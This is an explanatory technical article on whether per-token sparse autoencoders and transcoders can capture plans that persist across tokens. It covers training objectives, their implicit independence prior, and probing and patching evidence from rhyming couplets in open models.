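# Whether per-token sparse dictionaries can represent plans that persist across many tokens

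## What a per-token dictionary does, and what it would mean for it to represent a plan

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to read the internal states of a larger one. A language model turns each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. The SAE rewrites this list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries have a recognisable meaning. For example, one might respond to Polish surnames and little else. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early paper that applied the method to language models, and SAEs are now a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks.

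A standard SAE treats each token (a word or part of a word) separately, but a plan can persist across many tokens. A poet who picks a rhyme and then writes the line leading up to it follows one plan for ten or fifteen words, and language models sometimes appear to do the same. Most current methods for tracing a model's computations explain how it produced one particular word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes behaviour that unfolds over many words as still hard to trace and summarise. Whether a per-token dictionary can represent a plan depends a good deal on where in the text the model stores it.

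### How information moves between tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Almost all current models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer starts with a vector that stands for the token and passes it through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). Each layer adds something to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one position and one layer.

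A layer has two parts. Write $x_t$ for the activation at position $t$ as it enters the layer. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, the layer computes

$$m_t = x_t + \sum_h \mathrm{attn}_h(x_t;\ x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

$$x_t^{\text{next}} = m_t + \mathrm{MLP}(m_t)$$

The second line is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which applies the same nonlinear function at every position and takes only that position's vector as input. Only the first line involves other positions. Each attention head $h$ computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions and adds to $x_t$ a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Attention is therefore the only way information moves between positions inside the model, though the text also carries information forward, since each token the model writes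 becomes its next input. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", because it cannot move information between positions.

The equations impose two restrictions that matter for plans. First, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. Second, a head in the tenth layer can read only what other positions contain on entering that layer, so most layers at later positions can't use what the model computes in its last layers at an earlier one.

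### The dictionary

SAEs rest on a hypothesis about activations: that each is roughly a sum of directions, one per concept, with only a few present at any time. If a model has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, the directions must overlap, and a single coordinate will respond to several unrelated things. An SAE tries to recover the directions. It has an encoder, which computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

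$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_t + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z_t$ is the strength of that feature at token $t$. The whole vector $z_t$ is the token's code. It is usually several times longer than $x_t$, but almost all of its entries are zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets $b$ to make the following quantity small over a large body of text:

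$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_t\rVert_1\Big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. A more natural penalty would count the features in use, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the L1 penalty replaces it. As a side effect, the L1 penalty pulls every strength towards zero, including those of features that are clearly present.

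*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) removes the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero, and training minimises reconstruction error alone. A common variant makes $k$ the average over a batch of tokens, so that a token rich in content can use more features than a comma. In both versions, $k$ is the dictionary's sparsity budget. In the experiments in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), the dictionary holds 16,384 features and the budget is 20 per token, so about one feature in 800 is active at a time.

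A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. An SAE copies an activation. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and learns to reproduce its output, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(m_t)-\mathrm{TC}(m_t)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z_t\rVert_1$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(m_t)$ is the transcoder's output. Its features thus describe a step of computation, which makes it easier to trace how one feature contributes to another. The contribution of an earlier-layer feature to a later-layer one at the same token is the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. The gain does not seem to cost legibility. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

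SAEs and transcoders of this kind are per-token dictionaries, meaning that they compute the code for token $t$ only from the vector at token $t$. Their loss is also a sum of separate terms, one per token. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) argues that this form of loss implicitly assumes that tokens are independent.

The code for token $t$ can also carry information about earlier tokens. By the middle layers, attention has added a great deal of earlier context to the vector, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that part of the residual stream is often set aside for information about other tokens. Apart from positional information, the word "bank" enters the first layer with the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans, but a few layers later the vectors differ. A feature can therefore be active on a comma because of a name twenty tokens back. A per-token dictionary cannot,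 however, compare or combine activations from different tokens.

### What counts as a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a planning model to have an internal representation of a later token or concept that meets two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce that token or concept, at least two tokens ahead. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context in which the token or concept fits. They object that earlier studies tended to find information about a future token inside a model and call that planning. A model that always writes the same token, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, would meet that standard without needing a plan, because many of its future tokens are easy to predict from its activations.

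Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and choosing "an" over "a" depends on a word the model has not yet written. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, transcoder features for "accountant" are already active at "is". These features meet both conditions, because they promote "accountant" two tokens later and also promote the "an" before it through another group of features.

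"The capital of Texas is Austin" shows how the second condition can fail. A model may well have a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called. The representation encodes a later word without affecting the words in between, so it isn't a plan under this definition.

The second condition is demanding, and some would call the Austin case planning too. But the stricter usage has a practical advantage, because a monitor for hidden goals has to determine whether a goal is affecting what the model writes now, and the goal's presence in an activation is not enough to show that.

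In the accountant case, the features that Hanna and Ameisen found appear to represent the word "accountant" in any text about accountants. The dictionary has no entry for "plan to write accountant". A feature counts as part of a plan because of its effects at that point in the text, and you can't tell those effects from its label alone. Identifying a plan from a code therefore requires an experiment to test those effects, as well as a dictionary.

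Three methods recur in such experiments. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict information, such as the coming rhyme, from activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with the corresponding one from a run on a different text and check whether the output changes accordingly. In steering, they add a direction to the activations, or change a feature's strength, and observe what the model then writes. Hanna and Ameisen steered the planning features, setting them to zero in some runs and to five times their usual strength in others, and found that the features influence the choice of "an".

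### Three places to keep a plan

The two conditions concern what a representation causes and don't specify where it is located. The "accountant" example doesn't help much with location, because the plan has to last for only one word. For a plan that lasts longer, there are three possibilities, and how well a per-token dictionary can represent the plan depends on which one holds.

A model may store a plan in the activation of a single token, from which later tokens retrieve it by attention. This may happen with a rhyme that the model stores at the end of a line. A dictionary can show such a plan with one active feature at the token that holds it. Between that token and the ones that retrieve the plan, the codes will correctly contain no trace of it, because the activations contain none either. Anyone who inspects only those intermediate tokens will conclude that there is no plan.

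The connection between storing and fetching also lies outside the dictionary. Dunefsky and colleagues give a formula for how much an earlier token contributes to a feature at a later one. The contribution scales with the attention score between the two positions, which the model itself computes. Hanna and Ameisen treat the attention weights as fixed when they trace circuits. This lets them measure what a head brought forward from the earlier token, but it does not explain why the head attended to that token.

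Alternatively, every activation may carry the plan for as long as the plan is in force. This arrangement suits a per-token dictionary best, because the same feature can appear in each token's code and a reader can follow it along the text. The drawback is that repeating the feature uses up the dictionary's budget. With a budget of 20 features per token, a plan that lasts 100 tokens fills 100 of the 2,000 available places with the same information.

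Under the L1 form the price is easy to compute. Suppose the plan adds an amount $p$ along a direction of length one, at right angles to the other active features. If the dictionary gives it strength $z$, this part of the loss is

$$(p-z)^2+\lambda z$$

which is smallest at $z = p-\lambda/2$ when $p$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and at $z=0$ otherwise. So the best code omits a signal weaker than $\lambda/2$ entirely, and it does so at every token, whether the signal lasts for one token or five hundred. Steadiness earns nothing, because each token's term in the loss stands alone. The $k$-feature form has a similar effect, since a faint, constant signal has to rank among the strongest 20 at each token separately, against features for whatever word happens to be there. A plan can thus be present at every position and still be missing from every code.

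The third possibility is a plan spread over positions, so that no single activation contains it. For example, suppose one position holds a bit $a$ and another holds a bit $b$, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let the plan be whether the bits agree, with the model ending its answer with "yes" if they do and "no" if they don't. Knowing only one of the bits leaves even odds on the plan. The code at each position depends only on that position's activation, so it can reveal at most one bit, however large the dictionary or the sparsity budget.

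The two codes together contain all the information about the plan, but a linear probe on the joined codes would miss it. Such a probe computes a weighted sum $ua+vb+c$ and checks its sign. The scores for the two cases where the bits agree, (0,0) and (1,1), add up to $u+v+2c$, and so do the scores for the two cases where they disagree, (0,1) and (1,0). The scores therefore cannot be positive in both cases of agreement and negative in both cases of disagreement. Only a method that combines the bits nonlinearly would find the plan.

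In this case, patching in a first activation that holds the opposite bit turns agreement into disagreement and changes the final answer. Patching therefore gives a clear positive result at a position where no probe, however powerful, could read the plan. A causal effect at one position is weak evidence that the position contains the plan, since it may hold only a part that the plan depends on.

The toy case is artificial, and trained models may never keep a plan in such a pure form. A plan also can't stay spread across positions indefinitely, because the model computes each next token from the final activation at a single position. By the time the plan affects a word, attention must have gathered the pieces there. In the toy case, the MLP at that position could then compute whether the bits agree, and from that layer on, a per-token dictionary could in principle have a feature for the answer.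 The dictionary would show the plan when the model uses it, but only fragments of it earlier.

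## What the training objective assumes about time

A plan spans many tokens, but the loss that trains a standard SAE has no term that covers more than one. Each token adds its own reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, and training minimises the average. If the activations of a 200-token passage are recorded and then shuffled, each keeps the context it has already picked up through attention. The dictionary gives each activation the same code as before, so the total loss doesn't change. Two dictionaries with the same errors and penalties therefore score the same, even if one uses its features in long runs and the other at scattered single tokens.

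Researchers shuffle activations on purpose. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, does so because activations from the same document are very similar, which makes the training data less varied. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar collection for Gemma 2, shuffles activations in groups of about a million. Its developers guessed, but did not check, that a more thorough shuffle would add little. The procedure in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) keeps at most 512 random tokens from each text and mixes them in a buffer of 163,840 before drawing batches. The token just before a given one may therefore never enter the training data. These procedures discard no information that the loss could have used.

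The average also gives each position equal weight, so a comma counts as much as a word that changes the plot of a story. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Token Scale* that this rewards a dictionary for reproducing wording and formatting as well as meaning, and that all three compete for the same sparsity budget.

### The prior behind the sum

Lubana and colleagues turn this indifference to order into a precise statement by reading SAE training as Bayesian inference, a reading they take from older work on sparse coding in neuroscience. Suppose that hidden codes $z_1,\dots,z_T$ generated the activations $x_1,\dots,x_T$, and ask which codes are most probable given the activations. By Bayes' rule,

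$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_T)\ \propto\ P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid z_1,\dots,z_T)\;P(z_1,\dots,z_T)$$

The last factor is the prior. It expresses how plausible a sequence of codes is before anyone looks at the activations. Taking logarithms and changing the sign, the most probable codes are those that minimise

$$-\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid z_1,\dots,z_T)\;-\;\log P(z_1,\dots,z_T)$$

To get the SAE loss out of this expression, we need two assumptions. The first is that each activation equals its decoded code $\hat{x}_t$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The first term is then the total squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The second assumption is that every feature strength follows a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\nu|z|}$, independently of all other features and all other tokens. (SAE strengths are never negative,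 so only the positive half of the distribution matters.) The second term is then $\nu$ times the sum of the L1 penalties, again plus a constant. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ and dropping the constants leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert_2^2+2\sigma^2\nu\,\lVert z_t\rVert_1\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\nu$, this is the SAE loss, apart from the factor $1/T$, which doesn't affect where the minimum lies. The same steps also work in reverse. Anyone who minimises the SAE loss acts as if the prior over codes were

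$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\nu\sum_{t}\lVert z_t\rVert_1\Big)=\prod_{t}\exp\big(-\nu\lVert z_t\rVert_1\big)$$

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the joint probability splits into one factor per token, which means that codes at different tokens are independent. The factor has the same form at every $t$, so the codes all follow the same distribution. Lubana and colleagues prove this in Proposition 4.1 for the L1 form and three other common designs, including the one that keeps the $k$ largest features.

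The $k$-feature form has no penalty and instead requires exactly $k$ features to be active at each token. This constraint doesn't favour any set of $k$ features over another or connect a token's set to the one before it, so under the corresponding prior, every set is equally likely at every token. With a dictionary of 16,384 features and $k=20$, the size that Luo and colleagues used, two neighbouring tokens would share $20\times 20/16{,}384\approx 0.024$ features on average, or about one feature in every 41 pairs. Real text is very different, and Lubana and colleagues find that activations correlate strongly with the context before them.

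A corollary concerns the number of active features, written $\lVert z_t\rVert_0$. If the codes are independent and identically distributed, so is anything computed from a single code, and therefore

$$P(\lVert z_1\rVert_0,\dots,\lVert z_T\rVert_0)=\prod_t P(\lVert z_t\rVert_0)$$

with the same distribution at each position. The fifth token of a text and the five-hundredth have the same expected number of active features, although the later one has far more context behind it and, by the authors' measurements, occupies more dimensions. Suppose that the early token needs 12 features and the late one needs 30. With a fixed budget of 20, the dictionary uses eight features that the early token doesn't need and leaves out ten that the late one does. In a workshop version of their paper, Lubana and colleagues report that standard SAEs recover concepts and reconstruct activations less well as a sequence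 goes on. A plan that forms late in a long text would face the stiffest competition for a place in the code.

The corollary matters most when each token has a fixed budget of active features. It has almost no content in the L1 form, because a draw from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero. Taken literally, the prior has every feature active at every token, and sparsity appears only when training looks for the single most probable code. The variant that fixes only the average number of active features over a batch is less rigid. Lubana and colleagues treat this shared budget as a uniform penalty per active feature, which lets the objective treat each token separately again. Activating a feature for one token does leave fewer for the others, but in a shuffled batch of thousands, most of those others come from unrelated texts, so this dependence carries no information about order.

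### A budget smaller than the data

Proposition 4.2 assumes that the activations near some point $x$ form a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, and that the SAE may use only $K$ features at a time. As long as the same $K$ features stay active, the decoder can only produce points in a flat $K$-dimensional region, because it adds up $K$ fixed directions in varying amounts. If $K$ is smaller than $m$, that region cannot cover the surface, so the reconstruction error can be low only if the set of active features changes from one part of the neighbourhood to another. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

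Suppose the activations lie in a plane and vary in both length and angle, so that $m=2$, and the budget is a single feature. A dictionary with one direction every five degrees can still achieve a low error. No activation is more than 2.5 degrees from the nearest direction, so the squared error is at most 0.2% of the activation's squared length. But an activation that turns slowly through 30 degrees will pass through about six features, each active for a while before the next replaces it. A person reading the codes would see six unrelated events instead of one gradual change. With a budget of two features, one direction at each end of the arc would be enough, and their strengths would change smoothly.

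The paper's main text states the proposition for $K\le m$, but its appendix states it for $K<m$. The proof needs the strict inequality because two features can cover a flat two-dimensional sheet without switching. The version that Lubana and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 omits the proposition and keeps the looser claim that a budget can be too small for what accumulates over a text.

For plans, the result is weaker than it may sound. It guarantees that switching occurs somewhere in some neighbourhood, but sets no limit on the neighbourhood's size. "Nearby" means close among activations, not adjacent in a text, though adjacent tokens often have similar activations. It is also unclear whether real activations meet the condition, because Lubana and colleagues measure an effective number of directions across many texts, while $m$ is the number of directions around a single point. Changing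 one feature also counts as switching, so a code that goes from {plan, river, past tense} to {plan, boat, past tense} has switched even though the plan's feature stayed active.

### Paying for a passage at every token

An informal argument that circulated online in 2024 reaches a related conclusion without probability theory. Many of the features people hope to find are properties of a phrase, a passage or a whole text. For example, "this text is in English" is true at every token of an English passage, and the next token is unlikely to belong in the middle of a long Chinese passage. A per-token dictionary ignores this redundancy, so the feature counts against sparsity again at each position.

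Training could therefore favour local features, such as those for particular words, over features that hold for a whole passage. Or the dictionary could learn the passage-level feature but activate it only in patches where the reconstruction error outweighs the penalty. In this argument, such patchy activation is called "spurious localization" and is a plausible explanation for a common pattern in published dictionaries, where the texts that activate a feature most strongly share an obvious subject, but the tokens on which it is active within each text seem arbitrary.

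A single feature is enough to show the effect. With $\lambda=0.8$, the code for a signal of strength $a$ minimises $(a-z)^2+0.8z$, so by the earlier formula $z=\max(0,\,a-0.4)$. The example signal lasts for four tokens with strengths of 0.5, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.3, so it varies a little but never disappears. The first row of the table gives the signal, and the other rows give the codes that result from three ways of penalising the code.

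| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in the activation | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty at each token | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 0.16 at each token where the feature is active | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| One L1 penalty for all four tokens, with one shared strength | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the ordinary L1 penalty, the feature is active, inactive, active and inactive again over four tokens. Someone looking for where a plan begins or ends would find two false beginnings and two false ends.

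Part of the damage comes from the L1 penalty pulling feature strengths towards zero. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same kind of threshold for this effect. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call the effect shrinkage and reduce it by separating the choice of features from the estimate of their strength. Removing the shrinkage still leaves the flicker, as the third row shows. A fixed penalty for each active feature leaves the strengths intact, but activating the feature lowers the loss only when $a^2$ exceeds 0.16, which again means a signal above 0.4. The code now jumps between 0.5 and zero, so the gaps look even more like real events.

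In the $k$-feature form, the threshold changes from token to token. Suppose a plan has a constant strength of 0.4, and the twentieth-strongest of the other features has strengths of 0.3, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.7 at four successive tokens. With a budget of 20, the plan's feature is active at the first and third tokens and inactive at the second and fourth. Because the plan's strength is constant, this pattern depends entirely on how much else there is to represent at each token.

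The bottom row of the table applies a single penalty to the four tokens together. With one shared strength $z$, the loss is $\sum_t (a_t-z)^2+0.8z$, which is smallest when $z$ is the mean signal minus 0.1, or 0.3. Over 200 tokens, the same penalty would put $z$ only 0.002 below the mean. A signal too weak to outweigh the penalty at any one token can easily outweigh it over a passage, but only if the objective combines evidence across tokens.

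A per-token dictionary also wastes slots by recording persistent features again at every token. With $k=20$ active features per token, a 200-token passage has 4,000 slots. Five features that stay active throughout fill 1,000 of them, or a quarter. Recording each feature only at the token where it first becomes true would fill five. The dictionary proposed in 2024 works this way. Its code at each token lists only what is new, and its decoder looks back for the rest. Lubana and colleagues later built a method that similarly separates what context predicts from what it does not.

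The figure of five does not reflect the extra work of reading such a code. Someone who wants to know which features are in force at token 150 has to search the earlier codes as well as the one at token 150. The original argument also came with a warning that such a dictionary could become too powerful, with chains of computation across positions that are as hard to interpret as the original model. And the 1,000 places are a real loss only at tokens that could put them to better use, whereas a comma may well have places to spare.

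### How strong the preference is

Enough evidence overrides the prior. If a plan has a strength of 2 in every activation of a passage, the L1 code in the example gives it a strength of 1.6 at every token, and nothing in Proposition 4.1 prevents this. Although the prior assumes independence, it makes a feature that is active at ten successive tokens exactly as probable as the same feature active at ten scattered ones. The objective therefore penalizes a run no more and no less than scattered activity.

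The codes that a trained SAE produces can therefore be strongly correlated. Given the activations, the prior and the noise both split by token, so the result does too:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_t P(z_t\mid x_t)$$

Given $x_t$, the code $z_t$ does not depend on the activations at other tokens. The activations are still correlated, because attention has already mixed earlier context into each of them, so the codes are correlated too. But the per-token objective does not pool evidence across tokens. If a faint signal is ambiguous at one token, it stays ambiguous even when it is clear at the tokens on either side.

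At equal strength, the per-token penalty does not favour local features over long-lasting ones, because the benefit also comes per token. A feature that is active at 200 tokens is penalised 200 times, but it also reduces the error at each of those tokens. In the L1 example, using a feature of strength $a$ lowers the loss at one token from $a^2$ to $0.8a-0.16$, a gain of $(a-0.4)^2$ whenever $a$ is above 0.4. This gain per token is the same whether the feature is active at one token or many.

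The disadvantage appears when the same amount of signal is spread over more tokens. Suppose the squared strengths add up to 4. A signal with a strength of 2 at one token yields a gain of 2.56, while a signal with a strength of 1 at each of four tokens yields 1.44. Over 25 tokens, the strength at each is 0.4 and the gain is zero, so the best code omits the feature. The bias is against weak signals, and it affects passage-level features only to the extent that they are weaker at each token than features for individual words. This seems likely for many of them, but it depends on the model and cannot be derived from the loss.

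Local features may also be common because of an imbalance in the training data. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many features in a set of SAEs known as RES-JB mostly track simple statistics of the input. They suspect this is because any particular word or pair of words appears far more often than any particular wider context, so the dictionary gains more by learning it. Their remedy keeps the token-by-token loss but adds a lookup table that supplies a fixed vector for the current token, so the dictionary doesn't have to reproduce the word itself. An online account of the work reports that training on GPT-2 small, an early and small language model, generally reached the same quality eight times faster. This speedup suggests that frequency explains at least part of the tilt towards local features, though the per-token objective could also contribute.

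Rarity may matter less for plans than for other passage-level properties. If a plan reuses the ordinary features of its target word, as in Hanna and Ameisen's accountant example, the dictionary could learn those features from every text that mentions an accountant. The plan then only has to be strong enough, at the tokens where the model represents it, to be included in the sparse code.

Gaps in a feature's activity can have other causes. A narrower feature, often one tied to a particular word, may activate in place of a general feature at that word (feature absorption). Or the model itself may drop the signal at some tokens because later layers can recover it from elsewhere. One way to check is to measure how far each activation extends along the feature's direction, including at tokens where the code omits the feature. If the signal is still present in the gaps, as it was at 0.35 and 0.3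 in the table, the dictionary introduced them. Otherwise, the model probably dropped the signal at those tokens.

### One activation or several

A defender of per-token dictionaries can reply that, whatever the statistics of text, it is right to describe one activation at a time because the model's MLPs process each position separately. An MLP can't act on a feature that it can't read from the activation at its own position. An analysis that pools several positions could report a theme that is obvious to someone reading the whole passage but that no component of the model uses at any point.

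The 2024 argument against this objection is that, before the last attention layer, a vector can mean different things in different texts because the model can still resolve the ambiguity by attending to other positions. Suppose an activation holds only "use the second item on the list", and the list is earlier in the text. The second item might be "carpenter" in one text and "accountant" in another. The code is correctly the same in both cases, but it doesn't reveal which word the model is going to write. Considering only the current position would ignore the model's ability to find that word through attention.

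The reply is right about what the model can use, but attention also supports part of the defence. In the usual design, a head adds to position $t$ the sum

$$\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,W x_s$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix and the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ say how much position $t$ draws from each position $s$. Every earlier activation enters this sum separately. Whatever a head takes from position $s$, it takes from the vector $x_s$, so a good code for $x_s$ describes everything that position has to offer. What the code leaves out is which offers later positions will take up, and what they will amount to in combination. The single activation is thus a sensible unit for an inventory of what the model has stored where. It is a poor unit for the question of what the model is about to do, except after the last attention layer, where the vector at the current position has to contain everything that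 will influence the next token.

These arguments affect the three arrangements for a plan very differently. A plan held at one position avoids both the repeated penalty and the assumption of independence, because the code has to represent it only once. The plan only has to be strong enough to enter the code at that token, which may be easier if the token has little content of its own, such as a line break.

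The training objective causes problems when the model carries a plan at every position. Its prior and sparsity penalty discourage the dictionary from representing such a plan, though they don't rule it out. If the plan's signal is weak, its absence from the codes at some or even all positions doesn't show that the model has dropped it.

The only plans a per-token dictionary can't represent are those spread over positions, because its encoder computes $z_t$ from $x_t$ alone. This limit is separate from the prior, which Lubana and colleagues derive from the penalties and constraints on the codes, setting aside the encoder. Changing the loss to penalise neighbouring tokens less when they share features would reduce the penalty for representing a carried plan. No change to the loss would help with a spread plan, because the encoder would still receive only one activation at a time.

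## Where a model keeps a plan while it writes

The best evidence on where models keep plans comes from rhyming couplets. The first line sets the sound the second must end on, so a model can choose a rhyme several words before writing it. Researchers can look for that choice with probes, activation patching and steering, none of which requires a sparse dictionary. In a few models, the results suggest that the model stores the plan at the end of the first line and reads it back later. There is much less evidence on longer plans.

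### Traces of later words in ordinary text

In an early study, *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) predicted tokens beyond the next one from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. Their accuracy exceeded 48% at some layers. Such predictions don't require the model to have a plan, because the first word of a fixed phrase is often enough to predict the rest.

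In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) described two ways a model could come to hold information useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help later. Under the "breadcrumbs" explanation, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models. Later positions in a myopic model can still attend to earlier ones, but training doesn't use errors at later positions to adjust what the model computes at earlier ones. Because this training doesn't reward pre-caching, the gap in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one measures how much pre-caching helps.

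They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a signal that tells the model to output either $x_n$ itself or

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

An ordinary two-layer transformer appears to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ in its first layer and add up the ten previous values in its second, even though the output at position $n$ does not depend on $\sin(10x_n)$. In one version of the task, its loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

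Between the two layers, the sum is spread across positions. Ten activations each hold one term, and linear probes did not detect the total in any of them. Training can therefore produce this arrangement when a task requires it. But the sum isn't a plan, because the model doesn't choose any earlier output to fit it.

On ordinary text, by contrast, a small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Using earlier tokens therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 with normal training, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without preparing for future tokens. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, though pre-caching mattered more in larger Pythia models, tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their training texts were only 64 tokens long,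 so the benefits of a plan that lasts for several paragraphs could not have shown up.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from their methods. In Wu and colleagues' version of myopic training, the matrices that an attention head uses to read earlier positions are still trained for that use. Rofin and colleagues block the training signal before it reaches those matrices, which may make attention itself worse.

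They also identify a third way a feature can end up at a position where it has no immediate use. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position will also run at others. A probe may therefore find information at many positions simply because the model cannot easily switch the computation off.

Rofin and colleagues did use a sparse dictionary for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They removed SAE features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that mattered mostly for later predictions contributed less than others to a linear predictor of tokens up to five places ahead. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

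It is weaker evidence against plans as Hanna and Ameisen define them. Their accountant features help predict the next token, "an", as the breadcrumbs explanation requires, but they still count as a plan under their definition. An average over ordinary text is also a poor measure of planning in the passages where it would help most, such as the second line of a couplet.

### Reading a rhyme before the model writes it

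In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied how open models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, complete rhyming couplets. The models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In one example, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the second ends in "night". They recorded activations while each model wrote second lines for 1,000 couplets, and trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position to predict the rhyming word. They tested the probes on 200 others.

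As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, at any layer of the three models they tested. In the couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline predicted it far better than the control probes predicted words at that distance, so general predictability can't explain the result. The comparison somewhat favors the couplets, though, because the sound of "fright" already narrows down the possible endings.

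The probes did best at the last word of the first line and at the newline. They did much worse at tokens in the second line, even though these are closer to the rhyme and prediction in ordinary text gets easier closer to the target. This counts against assuming that a plan is equally present throughout the text it governs. If every activation carried the rhyme with the same strength and in the same form, the probes should have done about equally well everywhere.

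The probes might have missed a fainter copy of the plan, because they were linear, had only 1,000 training examples and had to pick one word from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. But a per-token dictionary would probably omit it too.

The newline's advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy difference between the newline and the first token of the second line rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, models of up to eight billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest model in each family showed one.

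Even a large difference could arise without a plan. The newline comes right after the rhyme word, and if attention copies that word to the newline position, a probe will find the rhyme there whether or not the model uses the copy.

### Which position the rhyme depends on

Ma and Rui ran activation patching experiments to find out whether the models use it. They used five pairs of first lines that were identical except for the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched one activation at a time from one line's run into the other's, sampled 20 completions for each pair, and counted how often the completion rhymed with the patched-in word.

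Patching the last word worked well in most models, particularly in the early layers. An activation in the first few layers contains little more than the word itself, so replacing it is much like editing the prompt, which makes this result less interesting.

The newline is the more informative position, and only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. In this model, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect of patching the newline rose to a peak of 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). Patching the newline had little or no effect at any layer in all the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could decode the rhyme there in those two models.

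The exact size of the effect is uncertain because it ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across the five pairs. The pattern seems reliable, since Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors estimated from 100 lines per rhyme and found the same crossover in Gemma-3-27B and no newline effect in the other two large models.

They also replaced the activations at all layers of one position at once. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme.

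| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
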